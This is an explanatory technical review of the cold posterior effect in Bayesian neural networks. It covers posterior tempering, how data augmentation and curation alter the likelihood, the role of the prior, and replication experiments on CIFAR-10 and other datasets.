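# Why sharpened posteriors predict better in Bayesian neural networks: data augmentation, data curation and the prior

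## What is the cold posterior effect, and why is it a puzzle?

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and averages the predictions of many weight settings. In theory, the distribution that Bayes' rule prescribes, called the posterior, should give the best predictions. In many experiments, a narrowed version of it predicts better. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, named this the cold posterior effect, after the "temperature" that controls the narrowing. Researchers have since proposed several causes but have not settled on one. The main candidates are the use of altered copies of training pictures in image classification, the way people select the original pictures, and poorly chosen assumptions about the weights.

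Ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts a network's weights, one small batch of examples at a time, to reduce the error, and ends with a single setting of the weights. But many quite different settings fit the same training data about equally well and then disagree about new inputs. Averaging their predictions should help, especially with the predicted probabilities, because the average is less confident where the individual networks disagree.

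### From prior to prediction

The Bayesian recipe starts from a prior, the distribution over weights that the modeller assumes before seeing any data. In practice this is nearly always an independent Gaussian with mean zero for each weight. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the observed labels for a given setting of the weights. For a classifier it is the product, over all training examples, of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior, the distribution over weights after taking the data into account:

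p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and D for the data. The negative log-likelihood, averaged over examples, is the cross-entropy loss that SGD minimises when it trains a classifier. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior is a penalty on the sum of squared weights, known as weight decay. So the posterior gives high probability to networks with a low training loss, including the weight decay penalty. SGD looks for one such network, whereas a Bayesian neural network averages over all networks, weighted by their posterior probability.

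Nobody can compute that average exactly for a modern network, so researchers approximate it. Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC) takes steps much like those of SGD, on small batches of data, but adds calibrated random noise to each step so that the weights keep moving through the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the full dataset at each step and converges to the exact posterior if run long enough, but it takes far more computation. Mean-field variational inference approximates the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight, adjusting the means and widths to make the fit as close as that simple shape allows.

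### The temperature

The temperature T is the number whose inverse is the power to which one raises the posterior:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) × p(θ)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary Bayes posterior. A value above 1 gives a "warm" posterior, which is more spread out than Bayes' rule prescribes, and a value below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated. If one weight setting is twice as probable as another at T = 1, it is 2^10 = 1,024 times as probable at T = 0.1.

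In an SG-MCMC sampler, the variance of the random noise added at each step is proportional to the temperature T. At T = 0 there is no noise, and the sampler reduces to SGD with momentum. Averaging the predictions of several networks trained separately this way amounts to a deep ensemble, which *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes as the limit as T goes to zero. The cold posterior effect is the finding that predictions on data not used in training are best at some T below 1.

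Likelihood tempering, a second kind of cooling that goes by similar names, raises only the likelihood, not the prior, to the power 1/T. Papers on variational inference mostly use this kind, often without mentioning a temperature. Their objective has one term for the fit to the data and another for the distance from the prior, and they multiply the distance term by a weight λ below 1. Wenzel and colleagues showed that this has the same effect as tempering the likelihood with T = λ.

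With a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior is equivalent to tempering the likelihood alone and multiplying the prior variance by T. A Gaussian prior with variance σ² has a density proportional to exp(−θ²/2σ²), and raising it to the power 1/T gives exp(−θ²/2Tσ²), a Gaussian with variance Tσ². Aitchison (2020) uses this identity in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* to treat the two operations as one phenomenon. The identity fails for other priors, such as the heavy-tailed Student-t, where cooling thins the tails as well as narrowing the distribution.

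Because of this identity, an experimenter who fixes the prior and lowers T for the whole posterior also effectively tightens the prior. At T = 0.01, a prior standard deviation of 1 becomes 0.1. Any gain could come from counting the data more heavily, from the tighter prior, or from both. One reader of Wenzel and colleagues' paper complained about this in online notes titled *How good is the Bayes posterior in deep neural networks really?*, nearly the same title as the paper's, and wanted separate temperatures for the prior and the likelihood.

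Papers also define temperature differently. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) uses "temperature" for the exponent itself, so a high temperature in that paper is a low one in this report.

### A worked example

Suppose we want to estimate the mean μ of a Gaussian with variance 1. The prior on μ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and we have nine observations with average ȳ. The posterior precision (inverse variance) is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the nine observations. Each of these is 1, so the posterior has precision 10 and variance 0.1. Its mean is 0.9ȳ, because the prior pulls the estimate a tenth of the way towards zero.

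Cooling to T = 0.1 multiplies every precision by ten, so the posterior variance falls to 0.01. The mean does not change. This is the same posterior one would get from 90 observations with the same average, under a prior of variance 0.1.

| | Observations counted | Variance of the prior in force | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes posterior, T = 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9ȳ | 0.1 |
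| Whole posterior cooled, T = 0.1 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.9ȳ | 0.01 |
| Likelihood tempered, T = 0.1 | 90 | 1 | 0.989ȳ | 0.011 |

The pattern in the middle row also holds for linear regression with Gaussian noise. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) shows that a cold posterior in this setting keeps the Bayesian mean and multiplies the covariance by T. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove the same rule for the mean-field approximation. A neural network's posterior is not Gaussian, so cooling it can change the network's average predictions as well as its confidence.

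### Why T = 1 should win

The case for T = 1 is a short theorem that McLatchie and colleagues credit to a 1975 paper by J. Aitchison (not the Laurence Aitchison of the cold posterior paper). *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors* (Bolik and Hofmann, 2024) restates it in modern form. The theorem can be described as a game with many rounds. In each round, a parameter is drawn from the prior, then training data and one extra observation are generated from the likelihood with that parameter. A forecaster sees the training data and announces a probability distribution for the extra observation. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to its actual value.

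Among the rounds that produced a particular set of training data, the extra observation follows the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution, by the definition of conditional probability. Any other forecast scores worse on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is positive whenever they differ. This holds for every possible set of training data, so no other forecast, including one from a cooled posterior, can score better on average than the Bayesian one.

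Temperature 1 is best on average over the prior, but a different temperature can be best for a particular true mean. In the example with nine observations, if the true mean is fixed at μ, the temperature with the best expected score over repeated datasets is 0.9 + 0.1μ². This is 0.9 when μ is 0, the prior mean, and 1.3 when μ is 2, and it averages exactly 1 over the prior. A best temperature slightly below 1 on one problem would therefore not be surprising. But the best temperature in this model is never below 0.9, and the best temperatures for neural networks are often below 0.1.

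The size of the gains is also odd. In the example, cooling to T = 0.1 lowers the average score by only about 0.002 nats of log probability per prediction, because nearly all the uncertainty about the next observation is noise in the observation itself. McLatchie and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from a Gaussian, varied the exponent on the likelihood from 0.01 to 100, and found that it made almost no difference to prediction once the sample was moderately large. They then proved that temperature stops mattering for prediction whenever the posterior concentrates around one point as data accumulate, whether or not the model is right. They add that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions of the proof. Temperature could therefore still matter for these networks, but that does not explain why lowering it should improve predictions.

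Aitchison tested the theorem by generating 50 data points from a known Gaussian process (a standard probability distribution over smooth functions), tempering the likelihood by varying amounts, and averaging over 20 runs. T = 1 performed best for both regression and classification, as expected. Wenzel and colleagues got the same result with synthetic data generated by a small network drawn from its own prior. Aitchison calls the opposite result on real image data "extremely concerning", since any artificial change to an accurate posterior should make predictions worse.

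The obvious reply is that the model is never accurate. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this point within weeks of the paper's appearance, in a postscript to his blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* He wrote that the full posterior is the right answer for a correct model, but that there are no correct models. Statisticians call a mismatch between the assumed prior or likelihood and the process that produced the data misspecification, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover it. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) states that when the model is misspecified, the Bayes posterior generally gives inadequate predictive uncertainty however much data one collects. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that there is little reason for alarm, because a modeller who believes the model is misspecified should act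 on that belief, and tempering the posterior is one way to do so.

That reply is fair but incomplete, because misspecification in general does not predict a cold posterior. Statisticians who worry about wrong models have mostly recommended a temperature above 1, so that the posterior does not become overconfident too quickly. Neural networks on standard benchmarks, however, predict better with less uncertainty than Bayes' rule gives, and sometimes much less. We still need to know what is wrong with the model and why the error favors a temperature below 1.

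### The two experiments of 2020

Wenzel and colleagues based their case on two quite different networks. The first was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Training used data augmentation, which randomly alters copies of each input and keeps the label unchanged. Here the changes were left–right flips and small shifts of the frame. The SG-MCMC sampler ran for 1,500 passes through the data (epochs), discarded the first 150, and then saved a network every 50, giving 27 networks to average.

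At T = 1, this average classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.358. A single ResNet-20 trained with SGD reached 92.22%, so the Bayesian average made about 50% more errors despite using over seven times as many epochs. Accuracy and cross-entropy both improved markedly below T = 0.1 and remained better than at T = 1 down to T = 0.0001, where the average also beat the SGD network. Taken literally, T = 0.0001 means counting each of the 50,000 training images 10,000 times, as though the network had been trained on half a billion images.

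The comparison with SGD changes the strength of regularisation as well as the method. Spread over 50,000 images, the prior amounts to a penalty on squared weights at least a hundred times weaker than the one in the SGD baseline, whose settings came from a recipe tuned for good test performance. So the 92.22% shows that the Bayesian network at T = 1 does worse than good standard practice, but not that averaging does worse than optimising the same objective. The sweep over temperatures avoids this problem because only T changes.

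The second network was a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional layers with a recurrent layer that reads text in order. It classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 20,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. The prior was the same and there was no augmentation. At T = 1, the Bayes posterior, the average got 81.95% right, with a cross-entropy of 0.425. The best predictions came at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Here the SGD baseline did optimise the same objective, prior included. It overfitted badly after ten epochs, so Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score from any epoch, which favours the baseline.

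The text model predicted best at a temperature well below 1 but also well above 0, so keeping some spread over weights helped. The image model did best with almost no spread, when its "posterior" was close to a collection of individually optimised networks. This difference bears on the explanations of the effect. Cooling also improved both models' Brier score and expected calibration error, two other measures of the quality of the predicted probabilities, so the higher accuracy did not come with false confidence.

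### A habit that predates the name

Cooling was already common in Bayesian deep learning. Wenzel and colleagues listed eight earlier papers that used a temperature below 1 or its variational equivalent. Those that sampled with SG-MCMC used temperatures from 1/5 down to below 0.001, and the variational ones used a weight λ on the prior term from 1/2 down to 0.00001. Two of the papers cooled by accident. Li and colleagues made an implementation mistake in 2016, and Zhang and colleagues' code tempered inadvertently, though they later added a proper study of it. Two others justified cooling by data augmentation, reasoning that five or ten altered copies of an image count as five or ten images. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at T = 1.

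The cold posterior effect mattered because researchers had spent years trying to approximate the Bayes posterior more accurately, assuming that this would improve predictions. If the exact posterior predicts worse than a sharpened one, that effort was partly misdirected.

Later studies also found the effect. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found it in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the value of its actions. They ran a Bayesian version of deep Q-learning, a standard method, on simple video games at temperatures from 1 down to 0, with 50 random seeds, and lower temperatures worked better. One might have expected otherwise, since such an agent uses its uncertainty to decide what to explore, and they had tuned its settings at T = 1. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*,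 Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained image classifiers without data augmentation at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The effect was pronounced with mean-field variational inference and weak with methods that maintain a set of interacting networks.

### Three places to look

The theorem assumes a correct prior, a correct likelihood and exact inference. If cooling reliably helps, at least one of these assumptions is false. Wenzel and colleagues named the same three possible causes.

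They at first thought the likelihood was the least likely cause, because the same function works well for SGD. But two common practices cast doubt on the likelihood. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the examples, and there is no agreed way to count these copies in the standard formula. Data curation keeps only examples whose label is clear, such as those on which several labellers agree. The resulting dataset has less aleatoric uncertainty, or label noise that more data would not remove, than the model allows for. Aitchison attributes the effect mainly, but not entirely, to the likelihood.

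The prior is suspect because researchers choose it for convenience. An independent Gaussian on each weight is easy to write down, but it is hard to say what it implies about the functions the network computes. Wenzel and colleagues' experiments also suggested that the prior was a problem, although no rescaling of the Gaussian removed the effect.

The remaining possible cause is inaccurate inference, since every result on a realistic network comes from an approximation. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler and judged it accurate enough. The post on Gelman's blog expressed doubt about this, raising the question of whether the problem came from the Bayesian approach or from a sampler that had hardly converged.

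## What does data augmentation do to the likelihood?

Data augmentation enters a Bayesian neural network through the inference procedure rather than the model. A researcher writes down a prior and a likelihood for the original images, then gives the sampler a newly flipped or shifted copy of each image on every pass through the data. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that augmentation is therefore undefined for a true Bayesian neural network. The remaining questions are which distribution the sampler draws from and whether that distribution is a reasonable choice.

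### The distribution the sampler draws from

Suppose there are N training images and K equally likely alterations t₁, …, t_K. At each step, an SG-MCMC sampler picks a small batch of images, applies one random alteration to each, and computes the gradient of the log-probability of their labels. It multiplies this gradient by N over the batch size to estimate the gradient for the whole dataset, then adds the gradient of the log prior.

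With small steps, the random choices average out, and the long-run distribution depends only on the average gradient. Averaging over batches gives a sum over all N images. Averaging over alterations gives a mean over the K copies of each image:

Σᵢ (1/K) Σⱼ ∇ log p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ) + ∇ log p(θ)

This is the gradient of the logarithm of

p_aug(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ᵢ [ ∏ⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ) ]^(1/K)

Each image's contribution to the log-likelihood is the average log-probability of its label over its K augmented copies. Its factor in the likelihood is therefore the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives that label on those copies. Each probability has exponent 1/K, so the image counts as one observation however many copies there are.

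Kapoor and colleagues derive the same data term for the variational inference objective, as do Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*. The term is therefore a general consequence of swapping altered images into an existing algorithm, and a better sampler would not change it.

### Why the result is not an ordinary likelihood

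A classifier's likelihood is a probability distribution over labels, so it has to sum to 1 over the classes. The geometric mean of a network's predicted probabilities across augmented copies of an image generally does not. For example, if the network gives two classes probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on one copy and (0.5, 0.5) on another, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67 for the first class and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.22 for the second, which sum to 0.89.

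Nabarro and colleagues object that the shortfall varies from image to image. It also varies with the weights, because the sum reaches 1 only when the network makes identical predictions on every copy of an image. The shortfall therefore doesn't cancel when the sampler compares two weight settings, as a constant one would.

In the example, rescaling the two geometric means to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25, which is a valid likelihood. The sampler instead uses 0.75 × 0.89, and the extra factor of 0.89 is a penalty of about 0.11 nats on any network whose predictions for the two copies differ this much. Summed over 50,000 images, such penalties could have a large effect. They favour networks that ignore flips and shifts, which is sensible, but they were not a deliberate part of the model.

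Wenzel and colleagues had worked through part of this in an appendix on what they call "dirty" likelihoods. They treat the alteration as a hidden variable, drawn at random, and the network predicts the label from the altered image. The probability of a label is then the ordinary average over copies, which is a valid likelihood. In the example, it is 0.7 for the first class and 0.3 for the second. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the sampler works with a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the hidden-variable model. For the first class, the bound corresponds to a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.70. They call the resulting distribution the Jensen posterior.

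They then move the discrepancy into the prior. They define w(θ) as the product, over all images, of the arithmetic mean over copies divided by the geometric mean. With the prior multiplied by w(θ), the Jensen posterior equals the exact posterior of the hidden-variable model under the original prior. They concede that the result is in a sense vacuous, since a suitable reweighting of the prior can produce any posterior. In the proof, they also wrongly take w(θ) to be at most 1, which would guarantee that the new prior is a proper distribution. An arithmetic mean is never below a geometric mean, so w(θ) is at least 1 and the guarantee fails.

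Rearranged, the identity shows that the sampler draws from the exact posterior of the hidden-variable model under the prior p(θ)/w(θ), which remains proper because w(θ) is at least 1. This implied prior favours networks whose predictions agree across copies. It depends on the training images and labels, so it is not a prior in the strict sense. Still, it shows that ordinary augmentation amounts to a valid likelihood plus a preference for invariance, with each image counted once. Wenzel and colleagues conclude from their version that one should not adjust the dataset size for augmentation.

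The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means of the label's probability depends on the augmentation. Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*, show that the logarithms of the two means differ by at most L²σ²/2, where σ² measures the spread of the alteration's parameter, such as a rotation angle, and L is the fastest rate at which the label's log-probability changes with that parameter. The two means are therefore close when the alterations are mild and the network is insensitive to them. The paper starts from the arithmetic mean, as the hidden-variable model does, and learns the range of alterations along with the weights. To make this tractable, though, it optimises a bound that again contains the average of the log-probabilities.

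### Do the copies count for too little?

In a second interpretation of the sampler's target, Kapoor and colleagues treat all NK altered images as the dataset. The sampler then raises the likelihood of each image to the power 1/K, which is likelihood tempering at a temperature of K. Standard augmentation thus gives a warm posterior on the augmented data, with K copies together counting as one observation. Cooling to T = 1/K cancels the exponent and restores the full product over copies. If that product is the right likelihood, the cold posterior is the Bayes posterior for the images that the network trained on, and the cold posterior effect comes from undercounting the data.

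The exponent 1/K does no harm if the network gives the same prediction on all K copies of an image, because the K factors then multiply to exactly the likelihood of the original image. But if the network treats the copies as unrelated images, it learns about each one from only 1/K of a label.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the second case with Gaussian process regression. They shift each input so far that the model assumes no correlation between the original point and its copies. The fit to the original points then matches the fit from tempering at temperature K, and it becomes visibly looser as K goes from 1 to 4 to 10.

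They also trained a small neural network on 50 points from a two-spirals problem, all in one quadrant of the plane, and added the mirror images across both axes, so that K = 4. They sampled with full-batch HMC, so poor inference is unlikely to explain the results. Without augmentation the network fitted the training points reasonably well but not perfectly, and with augmentation it fitted them worse. Tempering the likelihood at T = 0.1 gave a near-perfect fit. That is colder than the 1/K = 0.25 needed, by this argument, to undo the augmentation, so tempering probably did more than that here.

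The test on real images used a ResNet-18, a larger relative of the network in Wenzel and colleagues' experiment, on CIFAR-10. Across a wide range of temperatures, augmentation worsened the fit to the original training images, as the argument predicts. This is weak evidence, however, because augmentation makes the training task harder and tends to worsen the training fit of ordinary networks too. The more telling experiment compared different kinds of augmentation:

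| Augmentation | Approximate K | 1/K | Best temperature (test cross-entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical flips | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Random crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, which blends many varied distortions | much larger | much smaller | 0.0001 or below |

The best posterior temperature is lower when the augmentation is richer. For flips and crops, it is at or above 1/K, which suggests that an augmented copy provides less evidence than a full observation. Kapoor and colleagues expect this because the copies often closely resemble the original and the network's predictions on them are correlated.

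### One label for many copies

Restoring the full product wrongly treats the labels of the copies as independent. Nabarro and colleagues note that the labels would be independent if a different person labelled each altered copy. In practice one person labels the original image, and researchers assume the label also applies to the copies. A hundred copies of a cat image therefore share one human judgement, and multiplying a hundred factors counts it a hundred times.

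Kapoor and colleagues accept the point and note that, in the extreme case where every alteration returns the image unchanged, the full product raises the likelihood to the power K although the copies add no information. They say that T = 1/K is right only if the predictions on the copies are completely independent. They also wrote a likelihood with an explicit term linking the predictions on the copies to the prediction on the original, but found that it was much harder to sample from and gave no significant benefit.

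Nabarro and colleagues also object that nobody can say what K is, since even a narrow range of rotation angles contains infinitely many rotations. Using the full product would then mean K = ∞, and the data would completely outweigh the prior. In the earlier example with nine observations, counting ten copies of each in full would cut the posterior variance from 0.1 to 0.011. As the number of copies grows without limit, the variance goes to zero and the posterior concentrates on the average of the nine noisy observations.

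Researchers counted augmented data loosely before 2020. For example, in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) multiplied the dataset size by 10 for CIFAR-10 and by 5 for the much larger ImageNet, because plain augmentation gave slightly worse results than expected and affected calibration.

The factor of 10 came from five crop positions (four corners and the centre) times two for flipping. But their procedure cut 28-by-28 squares from padded 40-by-40 images, which allows 13 × 13 positions, or 338 distinct copies with flips. They reported that the exact factor mattered little after they slightly retuned the weight decay, and said the question needed more theory.

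Researchers still set the temperature by convention. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) suggests that a lower temperature may be reasonable with augmentation, since augmentation intuitively adds data, but leaves the proper treatment to future work. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) compares its new sampler with others on three image datasets. In the experiments with crops and flips, the paper uses T = 0.01 for all three datasets, on the grounds that augmentation makes the likelihood inaccurate.

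### Temperature as an effective sample size

An image with K augmented copies presumably counts as somewhere between one and K independent observations. In *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022) try to determine how many. They borrow from biostatistics, where standard methods model the correlation between repeated measurements of one patient, such as blood-pressure readings.

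Their simplest case is again the estimation of a mean μ. Each observation x is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². A copy adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ_η² to x, so it has variance σ² + σ_η², and two copies of the same observation have covariance σ². Suppose an analyst makes B copies of each observation and ignores the correlation. Tempering the likelihood then recovers the correct posterior exactly, at the temperature

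T* = (σ_η² + Bσ²) / (σ_η² + σ²)

The formula for T* comes from comparing two precisions for μ. B copies of one observation have precision B/(σ_η² + Bσ²) when their dependence is accounted for, and B/(σ_η² + σ²) when they are treated as independent. T* is the second precision divided by the first. It equals 1 with one copy and rises with the number of copies. As the added noise goes to zero, the copies become identical and T* approaches B.

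This temperature is above 1 on a scale that counts all Bn copies of the n images as data, as Bachmann and colleagues do. The usual samplers count only n, so converting to their convention means dividing by B. The best temperature becomes T*/B, which is at most 1, and the posterior is cold whenever T* is less than B. On this scale, Kapoor and colleagues' fully independent copies correspond to a temperature of 1/B, and the single shared label corresponds to 1. The ratio B/T* is the effective number of observations per image.

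Suppose there are nine observations, a prior variance of 1, σ² = σ_η² = 1, and ten copies of each observation:

| Treatment | Precision from each observation | Posterior variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original observations only | 1 | 0.10 | none needed |
| Copies with their correlation modelled | 0.91 | 0.11 | none needed |
| Copies counted as independent | 5 | 0.02 | 5.5 |
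| Usual sampler (average log-probability) | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

In this example, the usual sampler undercounts the data, and a cold posterior corrects this exactly. The augmented copies don't overwhelm the prior, however many there are, because the effective number per observation never exceeds 1 + σ_η²/σ², which is 2 here. Bachmann and colleagues use this bound to answer the argument about infinitely many copies.

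The example also shows how little cooling this mechanism can justify. As the number of copies grows, the corrected temperature for the usual sampler falls towards σ²/(σ² + σ_η²). To reach T = 0.01, the augmentation noise would need 99 times the variance of the data. The copies never contain more information about μ than the original observation did, so the cooling only recovers information lost to the added noise. Augmenting photographs is different because it adds the information that a shifted cat is still a cat, which has no counterpart in the Gaussian example.

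For regression, the same reasoning runs through the errors. Let the label be y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and ε is noise of variance σ_ε². An altered copy keeps the label y, so its error is ε plus δ, the difference between the value of f at the original and its value at the copy. All copies of one image share the same ε, and the correlation between the errors of any two is

σ_ε² / (σ_ε² + var(δ))

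If the alteration leaves the function's value unchanged, δ is zero, the errors are perfectly correlated, and the B copies count as one observation. If the function changes a lot from copy to copy, the errors are nearly independent. Bachmann and colleagues extend the argument to classification by using a hidden continuous score. They also show the correlation in an untrained ResNet-18 on pictures of cats and dogs. The residuals for 100 copies each of 20 cat pictures fall into clear clusters, while those for 2,000 separate cat pictures show no pattern.

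Beyond the case of estimating a Gaussian mean, tempering corrects the likelihood only approximately. In linear regression, provably no single temperature makes the tempered likelihood match the correct one at intermediate correlations. Strictly, each image should have its own temperature, since the same augmentation changes some images more than others. The best temperature for a neural network is conjectured to lie between 1 and B.

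### Tests with networks that ignore flips and rotations

The theory predicts that the less a network's output changes when its input is augmented, the less its posterior should need cooling. One can test this without knowing any correlations, and Bachmann and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10 with Wenzel and colleagues' sampler.

In one experiment on a ResNet-20 with random flips and crops, cooling the whole posterior and tempering only the likelihood gave the same best temperature. This suggests that, at least with augmentation, the better predictions did not come from the tighter prior that cooling the whole posterior produces.

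They then built a second ResNet-20 from group convolutions, layers whose outputs transform predictably when the image is flipped or rotated by 90 degrees. They used fewer filters to keep the parameter count about the same. This network was much less sensitive to flips and quarter turns than the standard one, but it was not exactly invariant because it used strided layers, which skip positions to shrink the image.

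The standard network and the group-convolution network had similar best temperatures when trained with flips and crops. Adding quarter turns markedly lowered the best temperature of the standard network but hardly changed that of the group-convolution network. This is the strongest result in the paper, because each network serves as its own control. If only the number of augmented copies mattered, the best temperature would have dropped by the same amount for both.

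The third experiment tested a case where no cooling should be necessary. It used a small network of four group-convolution layers without strides, augmented the data only with flips and quarter turns, and fixed the number of copies at 150 per image. In Bachmann and colleagues' convention, T = 150 corresponds to ordinary T = 1. The network performed almost as well at T = 150 as at its best temperature. Adding strides made the network less invariant, and its best temperature was further from 150. Adding a random rotation of 10 degrees, which these layers do not handle, moved the best temperature well away from 150 with or without strides.

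As a check, Bachmann and colleagues measured how much the output probabilities differed across the augmented copies of an image. The differences were smallest for the network they expected to be the most invariant, and they settled during the first passes through the data, before sampling began. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that one might therefore be able to estimate a good temperature early in a run instead of searching over a grid, but they did not build such an estimator.

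The experiments support the direction of the theory's prediction but do not test its numbers, because Bachmann and colleagues do not compute a best temperature for any real network from measured correlations and compare it with the one they found. The experiments also vary a different quantity from the one in the formula, where δ measures how much the true function changes under an alteration. A flipped cat is still a cat, so for most image augmentation the true function hardly changes, and the formula gives a correlation close to 1 and no need to cool, whichever network is used. The experiments instead vary how sensitive the network is to the alteration. It seems plausible that this sensitivity is what matters, since a network that is not already invariant to flips can learn something from flipped copies, but this does not follow from the regression argument.

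Every version of the counting argument limits how low the temperature can go. An image cannot count as more observations than the number of copies the network has processed, so the temperature should not fall below one over the number of passes through the data. Kapoor and colleagues ran their sampler for 1,000 passes, which gives a minimum of 0.001, yet the best temperature with AugMix was 0.0001 or lower. At 0.0001, each copy has the weight of ten independent labelled images, which would be too much even if the copies were fully independent. Some of the gain from cooling must therefore have another cause, even in networks trained with augmentation. Bachmann and colleagues themselves note that the cold posterior effect has other causes, and *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) concludes from its experiments that augmentation is sufficient to produce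 the effect but not necessary.

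## Does the effect disappear without augmentation, or with a correct likelihood for it?

If data augmentation causes the cold posterior effect, the effect should vanish when researchers train without augmentation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* tests this in an appendix. It runs Wenzel and colleagues' released sampler code for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with and without the usual flips and crops, and compares T = 1 with T = 0.1.

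They also varied the normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch of images, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in its batch, and the likelihood is no longer a simple product over images. Filter response normalisation (FRN) avoids this by computing its statistics from each image separately.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
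|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| FRN | yes | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| FRN | no | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

With augmentation, cooling removed almost 30% of the errors under either kind of normalisation. Without augmentation, cooling made both accuracy and cross-entropy worse. The choice of normalisation affected performance but not whether cooling helped or hurt.

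In the same results, augmentation raised accuracy at T = 1 by only 0.5 points with batch normalisation and 1.2 points with FRN, but at T = 0.1 it raised accuracy by 5.9 and 8.8 points. The best accuracy and the lowest cross-entropy in the table come from combining augmentation with cooling. Switching augmentation off therefore removes the effect by making the cold posterior worse, while the Bayes posterior performs about the same. It is still unclear why the Bayes posterior gains so little from flipped and shifted images, which help ordinary networks a great deal.

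The test is limited because each cell in the table comes from a single chain and there are only two temperatures, so it could have missed a slightly better one. The paper's abstract calls the effect "largely an artifact of data augmentation", while its appendix concludes that the 2020 results were "at least partly affected" by it. The appendix's wording fits the table better.

### Replications

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* repeats the comparison with more temperatures. Two of its five authors, Kevin Roth and Sebastian Nowozin, had also worked on Wenzel and colleagues' paper, and the team used the same sampler code. They trained a ResNet-20 with batch normalisation at six temperatures between 0.001 and 1, with three random seeds. Without augmentation, the cross-entropy at T = 1 was close to the lowest on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has about 73,000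 training photographs of house-number digits. With augmentation, both datasets showed the effect.

Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the runs with augmentation lasted 500 epochs and those without lasted 1,500. On SVHN the runs had equal length, but the augmentation was unusual. Besides shifting the frame and changing the brightness, it multiplied the contrast of every training image by a random factor between 0.45 and 0.55. Test images normally stay unaltered, so they probably differed systematically from the training images, and part of the gain from cooling on SVHN could be a response to that mismatch.

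Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, also saw the effect disappear on CIFAR-10 when they trained a ResNet without augmentation. They used a different stochastic-gradient sampler, so the result does not depend on one team's code. They considered their ResNet results compatible with either augmentation or a misspecified likelihood as the cause, and added that some prior they had not tried might also remove the effect.

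All these results concern test images of the same kind as the training images, and cooling can still help without augmentation when the test images differ. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* includes an experiment that used full-batch HMC to sample the posterior of a small network on handwritten digits. On the original test digits, the Bayes posterior did about as well as SGD. When random noise was added to the test digits, accuracy fell much faster at T = 1 than with SGD, and sampling at T = 0.001 closed the gap.

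### The disputed "clean likelihood" test

Wenzel and colleagues ran a version of the on/off test in 2020 and drew the opposite conclusion. They switched off augmentation and replaced batch normalisation with FRN, which gave their ResNet-20 a valid, or "clean", likelihood. Accuracy over three runs was highest at T = 0.0193, at 87.8% (standard error 0.16 points), compared with 87.1% (0.13 points) at T = 1. The cross-entropy was 0.393 (standard error 0.015) at T = 0.0193 and 0.392 (0.002) at T = 1.

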